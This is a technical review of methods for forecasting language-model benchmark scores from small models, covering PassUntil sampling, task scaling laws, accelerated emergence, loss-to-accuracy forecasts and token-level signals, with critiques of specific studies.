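OpenAI made this forecast in advance and across a large gap in compute, but it did not start from zero, because the small models could already solve every problem in the fit some of the time. OpenAI suggested that the same relationship holds for the problems it excluded, but the forecast did not test this, and those are the problems on which a sudden jump would be hardest to foresee. OpenAI also did not publish enough detail for anyone else to repeat the forecast.

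### Sampling until something works

Hu and colleagues built an open version of this kind of forecast. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model and checks each one with a program until r have passed, rather than drawing a fixed number of samples. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at 100,000, or 10,000 for HumanEval.

The stopping rule reduces the sampling needed for easy questions. With r = 1, a question the model gets right half the time needs two attempts on average, while one with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would require unlimited sampling. Under the cap, the model still has a 37% chance of never correctly answering a question with a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

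Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed K most probable. However, this estimate is too high on average because occasional early successes inflate it. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000 with r = 1 and about 2 in 10,000 with r = 2. A standard correction, (r − 1)/(K − 1), removes this bias but requires r to be at least 2.

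When success rates are tiny, it also matters what counts as a success. The Emoji Movie task asks for the film that a row of emojis describes, and an answer passes if it contains the title. Small models could pass by accident when the title was a common word such as "It", and larger models did no better on these questions. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions for this reason. They also removed 3 of the 50 questions in Date Understanding, a set of puzzles about calendar dates, because those questions already contained the answer.

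### A straight line for pass rates

To turn small success rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues derived a "task scaling law" from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the loss on the i-th token of a correct answer falls with the number of parameters N as $c_i N^{-\alpha_i} + L_{0i}$, where $L_{0i}$ is the irreducible part. Multiplying the token probabilities gives

$$\text{pass rate} \approx \prod_i e^{-c_i N^{-\alpha_i} - L_{0i}}$$

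This step assumes that one token sequence accounts for nearly all of the model's correct answers. They then assume that the irreducible loss is zero, so that a large enough model would always succeed, and that every token has the same exponent α. Adding up the constants as $c = \sum_i c_i$ leaves

$$\text{pass rate} \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \log(-\log(\text{pass rate})) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

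This is the earlier formula for exact match, except that tokens can now have different constants. The second form is a straight line, so if an evaluator plots log(−log(pass rate)) against log N, the values for a task that follows the law should fall steadily, even across model sizes where an ordinary graph of the score looks flat.

The double logarithm also makes early progress look larger than it is. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 6% covers 1.4 units on the vertical axis, and a rise from 6% to 90% covers another 3.3. A bend in the line that is hard to see among weak models can therefore greatly change when the task is solved.

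The assumption of one dominant answer is questionable, since Hu and colleagues sample answers because a question can have several correct ones. When many answers contribute, the pass rate is a sum of such products and need not follow a straight line. The main support for the law is therefore how well it fits the data.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the assumption of zero irreducible loss. Using checkpoints of the Pythia models, they fitted several laws to pass@k, including one based on the likelihood of reference solutions. Their law based on compute predicts the negative logarithm of the pass rate and includes a constant for irreducible loss. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the constant was about 2 with one attempt per problem, which would limit the pass rate to 14% at any amount of compute.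 With 100 attempts, it was close to zero. On the harder MATH benchmark, it was still 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which implies a limit of 64%.

These limits should not be taken literally, since later models solve nearly all of GSM8K at the first attempt. Another of the group's fits, which treated parameters and training tokens separately, gave a single-attempt constant of 3.87 for GSM8K, which implies a limit of 2%. The constants seem to describe how Pythia's progress levelled off under a particular formula. Still, they show that the simple straight line can fail to fit single-attempt results, which are what most benchmarks score.

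### Predicting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for each model. They fitted the law to the six models from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the pass rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

Each prediction was made with two kinds of fit. The dataset-level fit is a single line through the pass rates averaged over all questions. The question-level fit uses a separate line for each question and then averages the predictions, because questions can improve at very different speeds. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 35% at 0.2 billion parameters and 80% at 1.5 billion. On a harder one, the three smallest models had no successes, and the 1.5-billion-parameter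 model reached only 0.8%.

Fitting a line requires several non-zero points, which the hardest questions lacked. For these questions, Hu and colleagues measured the loss on a correct answer and extrapolated it to the larger model. They then converted that loss into a pass rate using the relationship they had found on easier questions. The slope of this relationship was 0.22 for HumanEval in the code series, 0.43 for Emoji Movie and 0.96 for Date Understanding. The same loss can therefore correspond to different pass rates on different tasks, so researchers have to measure successes on each task before they can use loss to predict its pass rate.

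The results, with the relative error of each prediction in brackets, were:

| Task and training data | Actual pass rate | Dataset-level prediction | Question-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21.3%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
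| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.2608% | 0.2381% (−8.7%) | 0.3112% (+19.3%) |

Fitting each question separately cut the average error from about 12% to 6%. The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best of the eight results. On Emoji Movie, the question-level method was off by 19%, and the simpler method did better.

The 0.05% error is also partly luck. Hu and colleagues' pass rates for the two HumanEval problems above are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests they drew 1,600 samples per problem. If they used that many throughout, chance would typically shift the measured average by around half a percent of its value, ten times the reported error.

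These forecasts also extrapolate over only a small increase in scale. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much compute, whereas the forecasts for GPT-4 spanned a factor of up to 1,000 in compute. Its pass rate was still 6% or less on every task. On Date Understanding, a model that got the year right and picked a day at random would be correct 0.27% of the time, not far below the actual rate of 0.35%. The forecast could therefore be accurate even if the models had learned little more than how to write a plausible date.

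The evidence for the law is better at higher scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of line to 12 benchmarks, using compute instead of parameter count, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit. Their predictions for single attempts on HumanEval were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, or about 5% of the actual score. An extended formula that includes the number of attempts predicted pass@k with an average error of 8%.

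Krajewski and colleagues fitted the line only to scores at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Their results support the law once an ability has started to show. Hu and colleagues tested it closer to zero, but over a much shorter distance.

### Accelerated emergence

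Even at this finer resolution, pass rates on five tasks rose faster than the law predicts, so the plotted line bends downwards. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The five come from a set of eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks in BIG-Bench, in which a model must infer an odd rule from four examples. One task is to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another is simply to copy a list of letters.

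A need for several reasoning steps can't explain this bend, because such steps spread a jump out, as Hu and colleagues prove. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and the pass rate on step i is $e^{-c_i N^{-\alpha_i}}$, then

$$F(N) = \log(-\log(\text{pass rate})) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$$

The slope of F against log N is minus the average of the steps' exponents, weighted by each step's share of the remaining loss. The second derivative is the variance of the exponents with the same weights, which can't be negative, so the line either stays straight or gets flatter. The proof doesn't rule out a role for reasoning steps, because a single step could improve faster than the law.

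Their own explanation is that several circuits compete. If the pass rate on each circuit follows the law and the best one determines the result, then

$$F(N) = \min_i\,(\log c_i - \alpha_i \log N)$$

If each circuit's negative log pass rate falls as a power of model size, and the model uses whichever circuit succeeds most often, then the model's curve on a log-log plot is the lowest of several straight lines, so it can only bend downwards. For example, suppose that at 100 million parameters, circuit A succeeds 1 time in 10,000 and has an exponent of 0.1, while circuit B succeeds 1 time in 100 million and has an exponent of 0.5. B overtakes A at about 570 million parameters. Someone who had tested only smaller models would see A's slow progress and predict a pass rate of 0.3% at 10 billion parameters, but B would raise it to 16%.

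The text describes the theorem as a majority vote among circuits, but the formula takes the best circuit. The proof would not hold for a majority vote, because one excellent circuit out of three could not succeed alone. The curve fitted to the data uses a third rule, a weighted mixture of two circuits. It has four adjustable constants and at most seven points to fit, so its better fit than a line with two constants is unsurprising. Each task also had only 20 questions.

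Hu and colleagues borrowed the idea of competing circuits from research on grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a network can solve some tasks either by memorising examples or by learning a general rule. The circuit for the general rule takes longer to learn but uses the network's parameters more efficiently, so the network eventually relies on it. Their account concerns a single network during training, so applying it to a series of models of different sizes extends it.

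A follow-up from the same research group gives this step some experimental support. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small one-layer transformers on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113). When they added a second task that required pure memorisation, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the models were about 1,570 times larger than they needed to be without the second task. The experiment shows that competition within a network can greatly delay an ability, but not that the language models contained a fast-improving circuit whose successes were too rare to detect.

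If different circuits in a model compete, forecasting becomes much harder, because even perfect measurements of the pass rate would mostly reflect the circuit that is ahead at the time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown, stronger circuit could take over in larger models and invalidate any curve fitted to early progress. For the tasks whose improvement accelerated, they only fitted curves after the fact and did not attempt predictions.

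### Where sampling stops working

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because the noise from guessing hides small gains. On a four-option test, it takes about 75 million answers for a rise from 25% to 25.01% to be twice the standard error. For written answers with a floor of zero, 30,000 attempts are usually enough to detect a success rate of 1 in 10,000, which is the same size as that rise.

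The checker also has to accept wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that PassUntil could use GPT-4 as a judge, for instance by counting an answer as a pass if GPT-4 prefers it to the answer GPT-4 wrote itself. But if a judge accepted one bad answer in 1,000, a model with no ability would appear to have a pass rate of 0.1%, a hundred times the smallest rate PassUntil is meant to detect.

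Finally, some tasks are so hard that even 100,000 samples may not include a correct answer. On three of the eight unnatural tasks, the models with 0.03 or 0.1 billion parameters never produced one, so Hu and colleagues had one or two points too few for a proper fit. More sampling might fill these gaps, but each tenfold drop in the success rate requires ten times as many samples. Of the three remedies, only the likelihood of a known answer still gives a number for such questions with a fixed amount of compute, and researchers must then work out what that number implies for the score.

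## Why do forecasts from loss to benchmark accuracy often fail?

Several groups have tried the two-step forecast, using small models to fit one curve from compute to the loss on correct answers and another from that loss to a benchmark score. These forecasts have come within a point of the real score on some benchmarks and missed by more than ten points on others. The failures have two main causes. First, a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Second, the curve that links loss to accuracy changes with the benchmark, the training data and even the format of the questions.

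### Two fitted curves

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues fitted both curves to a "ladder" of 16 small models. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of data. They then used the curves to forecast eight benchmark scores for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family.

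Their first curve is the Chinchilla formula, except that L is now the loss on the correct answers to one benchmark. They measure it in bits per byte of text, so that the choice of tokeniser matters less. The second curve is S-shaped:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

For MMLU, the fit gave a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. A model with a very high loss would therefore score 26%, about the same as guessing, and one with a loss of 0.62 would score 63%.

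The steeper this curve is, the more an error in the first step changes the accuracy forecast. Halfway up the MMLU curve, an error of 0.01 bits per byte moves the forecast by 0.9 points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, the curve is steeper (k is 12.74) and the same error moves the forecast by 2.3 points. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, has a much shallower curve. Its predicted loss was off by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 19% for the larger one, but the accuracy forecasts were off by only 3.1 and 3.5 points.

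### How well the forecasts did

Meta used the same two steps for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude in compute and came close to the model's actual score.

An earlier version starts from the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the answers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the average error rate over 17 benchmarks followed

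$$\text{error}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

If ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer, this formula gives the probability that at least one token is wrong, which is one minus the earlier exact-match formula. Gadre et al. instead fit all three constants to data.

Krajewski and colleagues fit benchmark scores directly to compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescale the scores so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

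| Forecast | Compute of the target model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre, average of 17 benchmarks | About 20 times all the fitted models combined | 0.05% to 2.9% of the actual error rate |
| Gadre, single benchmarks | The same | 1.9% to 82% of the actual error rate |
| Bhagia, 8 benchmarks | 31 and 75 times the whole ladder | 4 points on average, 11 at worst |
| Krajewski, 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the largest fitted model | 2 points on average, 5.6 at worst |

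Gadre's average accuracy across benchmarks was far easier to forecast than accuracy on individual benchmarks, presumably because many of the errors cancel in the average. For models trained on RedPajama, a large public text collection, the forecast was off by 0.05% for the average and 26% for HellaSwag. The average may be enough for a developer choosing between two training recipes, but warning of a particular ability requires forecasts for individual benchmarks, which have large errors.

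The forecast for the average also depended on including a model fairly close to the target. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. That model had used nearly nine-tenths of the compute in the fit. They also chose the 17 benchmarks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance, so the average excludes any ability that emerges only at larger scales.

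The ladder forecasts came within about two points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks. They did worst on ARC Challenge, where they were 10 and 11 points too low. Meta's forecast had succeeded on ARC Challenge, the only benchmark it covered, but that success did not carry over to another model family. Much of the ladder forecasts' error there came from the first step, which predicted too high a loss. When Bhagia and colleagues used general web text for the intermediate loss, as Gadre had done, the ARC Challenge errors shrank to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag got worse.

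Bhagia and colleagues propose checking, before the large model is trained, how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.33, so a stable loss is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

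It is also unclear whether predicting loss as an intermediate step helps. In Krajewski's comparison, direct fits had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two kinds of two-step fit. The proposed explanation is that errors in the first step grow in the second. By contrast, when Bhagia and colleagues merged their two curves into one formula, the average error grew to more than 30 points.

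The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Bhagia's merged formula has seven adjustable constants fitted to only 16 models, whereas Krajewski's has two constants fitted to dozens. Krajewski's main fits also keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and extrapolate less far. A simple formula with plenty of data may well beat a two-step forecast when extrapolating to seven times the compute, but that doesn't tell us which would do better at a thousand times.

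### A change of format

In all of the ladder forecasts above, the evaluator attaches each option to the question separately, measures its loss, and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The more familiar format lists all the options in the prompt and asks for a letter. Small models score at chance in this format even when they do fairly well in the first.

As the two large OLMo models trained, their accuracy in the lettered format started at chance, then rose rapidly at around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each model's accuracy rose at nearly the same step on every benchmark. This suggests that the models had learned to connect a letter with the option beside it, since they are unlikely to have learned science, social reasoning and general knowledge all at once.

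Given the models' batch sizes, the two jumps occurred after roughly 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² operations. The largest ladder model had used about 2 × 10²¹, or about a sixth as many. This explains why the ladder had no useful data for fitting the second curve, although two runs are too few to establish a threshold. The jump also gave the relationship between loss and lettered accuracy an odd shape that an S-shaped curve couldn't describe, even with the large models' own checkpoints.

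Bhagia and colleagues eventually forecast MMLU accuracy in this format to within half a point. They used only checkpoints from after the jump, so they first had to train the 7-billion-parameter model about halfway and the 13-billion-parameter model a quarter of the way. Their method is useful for predicting a final score, but it can't predict the jump.

### The wrong options

Even when the format stays the same, the loss on the correct answer leaves out the probabilities of the other options, which also affect accuracy. In their 2024 paper on multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate accuracy from the log-probability of the correct option. They convert it into a probability, divide that by the total for all the listed options, and check whether the resulting share is the largest.

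The first conversion loses nothing, since a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. The trouble starts at the next stage. Here is an example with invented numbers for a four-option question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
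| Log-probability of the correct option | −4.61 | −3.91 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.615 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

A larger model can give the correct option twice the probability that a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because the probability of the most likely wrong option may have tripled. Anyone tracking only the loss on the correct answer would see progress.

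A model learns what a plausible answer looks like as well as which answer is right, so the probabilities of right and wrong answers can easily rise together. If a question asks for a planet, a better model will probably give more probability to both Mars and Venus, and less to words that aren't planets. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options did tend to rise together as compute increased, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

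One study tested five families of models, including Pythia, on 12 benchmarks. For each question, it calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across each family's models. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to all the options. Correlations were lower still when the score was accuracy, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

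The further drop at the last stage occurs partly because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so its rank correlation with compute can't be perfect. If every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the correlation is 0.87 when the switch comes halfway along the series. It is below 0.75 when the switch comes within the first or last quarter, even though accuracy never falls as models get larger. This limit doesn't apply to the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because an option's share can take any value between 0 and 1.

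Replacing accuracy with the Brier score does not help either. Its correlations with compute were about as low as those of the correct option's share of the probability, from which it is calculated. Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, but a smoother score can be just as hard to predict if it still depends on the incorrect options.

Averaging over many questions partly solves the problem. Krajewski and colleagues found that the log-probability of the correct answer, general loss and the Brier score all tracked average accuracy closely within their own series of models, with R² above 0.95 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among wrong options don't simply cancel in an average, because such a shift affects accuracy only if one of those options is probable enough to beat the correct answer.

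If the mix of close and easy questions changes gradually as models grow, average accuracy will follow a smooth curve even though results on many individual questions are erratic. But the loss on correct answers doesn't guarantee that this pattern will continue beyond the largest model in the fit.

### Adding the wrong options to the forecast

The obvious remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well. Bhagia and colleagues tried this with a second loss, the negative logarithm of the correct option's share. In the example above, this loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92 nats, so it would have shown that the larger model was doing worse.

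This loss predicted accuracy better in the second step, cutting the average error from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the overall forecasts got worse. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average error rose from 5.2% to 8.4%, and the error in the MMLU forecast rose from 0.6 points to 9.

A loss that includes information about the wrong options is harder to extrapolate accurately enough because it varies within a very narrow range. On PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a model with a loss of 0.65 already scores 83%. A tiny error in the extrapolated loss therefore becomes a large error in accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the extrapolated loss on PIQA was off by only 0.6%, but the final accuracy forecast was off by 2.9%. The fitted curve from loss to accuracy would have been off by only 0.9% if given the actual loss. The other loss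 is easier to extrapolate but leaves out information about the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question. A model switches from wrong to right when the log-probability of the correct option exceeds that of the most likely wrong option, so forecasting the switch depends on the difference between two trends. Suppose the wrong option's log-probability is 1 nat higher, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.50 nats to the correct option and 0.30 to the wrong one. The two are equal after five tenfold increases. If the wrong option actually gains 0.25 nats each time, it takes four increases, and if it gains 0.35, nearly seven. An error of 0.05 nats per tenfold increase would hardly show in a graph of the loss, but it changes the compute needed for the switch by a factor of ten or more. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether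 anyone can fit such trends accurately enough to use them.

### How often does a smooth trend exist?

All of these forecasts assume that performance on a task improves smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often it does on the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models. They looked for tasks where performance closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

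Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 showed one of five patterns: scores got worse as the loss improved, went up and then down or the reverse, followed a trend buried in noise, showed no trend, or jumped in a sudden "breakthrough" that would have been hard to predict from the flat scores before it.

The 39% applies to a particular set of models and isn't a general success rate. Most of Gadre's models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and some tasks with no trend may have been too hard for them. But anyone waiting for an ability to emerge has the same problem, because the task is still too hard for all the models they have. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for CommonsenseQA, which was among Gadre's 17 benchmarks with an early signal but didn't improve steadily.

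The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the general loss. Lourie and his co-authors compared models trained on C4, which consists of filtered English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

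Both comparisons used the same models and differed only in the horizontal axis. The results probably differed because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has to be quite strong to match the code loss of a model trained on RedPajama. If so, loss on code is a misleading way to compare the two models' knowledge of English.

Differences in experimental setup also matter. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a project that trains small models on many data collections. On three of the ten, Lourie and colleagues saw a different kind of trend in DataDecide's results than in Gadre's. CommonsenseQA improved cleanly in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in DataDecide's, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU rose in both, but the shape and noisiness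 of the curve differed. The BoolQ result is the least worrying of the three, since testing models with a wider range of losses would fix it.

### Does loss determine ability?

These results seem to conflict with other evidence that loss is a very good guide to what a model can do. The strongest such evidence comes from models that share the same training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints that differed in size, architecture, tokeniser, training settings and training data. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted a curve of the form

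$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

where the two E terms are irreducible losses.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, moved it slightly. Most other changes had little effect. Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a very different design that processes text through a running internal state, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same text. So two models that reach the same loss on the same training data should also have similar losses on benchmark answers, whatever their size or design.

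This explains part of what Lourie and colleagues found, since their reversals on HellaSwag and CoQA came from comparing models with different training data. It also fits a test in which Krajewski and colleagues retrained their models on C4 alone. Scores on general questions still rose smoothly, but scores on code and maths fell to about chance.

However, the curve predicts another loss, not accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that a Mamba model never rose above chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other benchmarks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure progress while accuracy is still at chance, but even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown when, or whether, accuracy would start to rise.

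In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the link between loss and accuracy directly. They trained hundreds of transformers with 4 to 134 million parameters, in two versions that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep signals inside the network at a steady size. On tasks easy enough for such small models, including an easier set of ARC questions, accuracy plotted against loss followed the same curve for both versions. Lourie, who also led the 2025 critique, now argues that loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stay the same.

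This is consistent with the earlier paper. Two models with the same loss can have the same abilities even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be at a loss that no model has reached. Suppose every model with a loss of 2.0 fails at three-digit addition and every model with a loss of 1.8 succeeds. Loss then determines the ability, but someone who has only trained models down to a loss of 2.1 has no way of knowing that or where the threshold is.

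The same-loss rule still helps developers choose between designs, even if they don't know when a given ability will appear. If one design reaches every loss with less compute than another, it will also reach any given ability with less compute.

The 2026 experiments also show that small models are unreliable guides partly because of how researchers train them. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With only 4 randomly chosen combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning could therefore make the early part of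 a curve look irregular when the underlying trend is smooth.

Long extrapolations remain unreliable even with better tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because more distant forecasts depend more on the irreducible loss, which small models barely constrain. Bhagia's fit for CommonsenseQA may be an example. It estimated the irreducible loss as 0.00 and predicted a lower loss than either large model achieved.

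Finally, the rule stops applying when the training data change. Developers often alter the data between generations of models, adding more code or mathematics, hoping to improve particular abilities. They can still measure the new model's loss on correct answers, but they can't assume that the old curve will convert that loss into the right score.

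## Which token-level signals forecast success better than average loss?

Average loss counts every token equally, although most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict and only a few determine whether it is right. Several groups have tried to forecast scores from individual token probabilities instead, and these forecasts are usually more accurate than those based on average loss. But some of the improvement comes from other information the forecasts use, and very few of the tests start when the score is still at its minimum.

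### What an average leaves out

Suppose a solution to a maths problem has 100 tokens. Ninety-five are routine wording, and five carry the reasoning, such as the choice of operation or the result of a sum. Here are two models with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each routine token | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each crucial token | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average loss (nats per token) | 0.134 | 0.135 |
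| Chance of getting all five crucial tokens right | 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

Models A and B have practically the same loss. But if choosing a different routine token changes only the wording, model B solves the problem about 3,000 times as often as model A.

The probabilities of the wrong tokens also matter, as they do on multiple-choice questions. If the correct token has a probability of 0.10, it could be the model's second choice or its ninth. The model is probably closer to solving the problem if the correct token is its second choice, even though it would still write a different one.

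Patel and colleagues build on this idea, arguing that a model that cannot yet solve a task may still give high probability to the crucial steps of an expert's solution as it reads them. This is plausible, but reading the solution makes the task easier. Before predicting the tenth step, the model has seen nine correct ones, which it might never have produced by itself.

### The likelihood of one reference solution

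The simplest such signal is the probability of a whole reference solution, which leaves out every other correct answer. It equals the model's pass rate multiplied by the share of its correct answers that match the reference word for word:

$$\ln p(\text{reference}) = \ln(\text{pass rate}) + \ln(\text{share})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and has a loss of 0.5 nats per token on a particular correct solution of 200 tokens. The solution's log-probability is −100 and the logarithm of the pass rate is −3, so the logarithm of this solution's share of the pass rate is −97. If a better model has a loss of 0.4, the solution's log-probability rises by 20 nats. A higher pass rate can account for at most 3 of them, because it cannot exceed 100%. The other 17 or more come from the model concentrating on this particular wording and order of steps.

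So nothing guarantees that the likelihood of a reference solution will track the pass rate, and researchers have to check whether it does. Schaeffer and colleagues did this in their 2025 work on pass@k with the Pythia models. They fitted

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = \xi_k + K_k\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa_k}$$

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions and the three constants depend on the number of attempts, k. (The text describes an average of log-likelihoods, but the formula averages the probabilities themselves, which would let the few most probable solutions dominate.) They compared this law with one based on compute and another based on parameters and training tokens.

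They used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and drew at least 16,384 answers per problem from every checkpoint. The target was the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of training. They fitted each law to the checkpoints below some limit on compute, predicted the target's pass rate, then raised the limit and repeated the test. This also showed how early the fitted constants settled down:

| Law based on | Range of compute with stable constants, GSM8K | Range with stable exponents, MATH |
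|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude | 3 |
| Parameters and tokens | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 for parameters, 1 for tokens |
| Reference likelihood | 5 | 2 |

On GSM8K, checkpoints with about 100,000 times less compute than the target gave nearly the final constants for the reference-likelihood law. This advantage disappeared on MATH, and Schaeffer and his co-authors don't know why.

Even on GSM8K, stable constants did not improve predictions. All three laws were about equally accurate, though the reference-likelihood law did slightly better with few attempts per problem and slightly worse with many.

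The comparison also seems to have favoured that law, because its input is the model's own reference likelihood and the paper describes no step that forecasts this likelihood from models that take less compute to train. The prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model therefore appears to use a measurement of that model after training, while the other two laws need only numbers that a developer knows in advance. A full forecast would have to extrapolate the likelihood first, which would add another error. The law is more useful for estimating, with little compute, the pass rate of a model that already exists.

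Schaeffer and colleagues find the close relationship surprising, given how many valid solutions a problem can have. They ask whether it holds on other benchmarks and whether it would still hold if developers optimised for it. Their models were all trained on the same text, so the ability to write in the style of the reference and the ability to solve problems may have improved together, which might not happen across models from different developers.

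### Choosing the text and weighting the tokens

If a reference solution is a poor match for how models write, a different solution might work better. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk et al., 2025) takes this approach with rBridge, a method that uses a small model to predict how a larger one will do on reasoning tasks.

As training continued, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, fluctuated and tended to fall, although larger models improved on the same training data. The smaller model's loss on the benchmark's own solutions improved smoothly. But on other benchmarks, where the model assigned very low probability to the reference text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Reference texts can contain phrases that are rare in ordinary writing, and the loss then partly measures how well the model predicts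 those phrases.

rBridge replaces the benchmark's solution with reasoning written by a much stronger model. On five benchmarks, this cut the small model's average loss by 75%. It then weights each token:

$$\text{weighted loss}_i = -\ln p_{\text{small}}(\text{token}_i) \times w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability the stronger model gave to the token, averaged over the token's letters and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The probability is averaged because the two models may split text differently. The idea is that a strong model is more confident about necessary steps than about layout choices, such as whether to start a new line. However, confidence is an imperfect guide to importance, because a strong model is also nearly certain about the second half of a long word.

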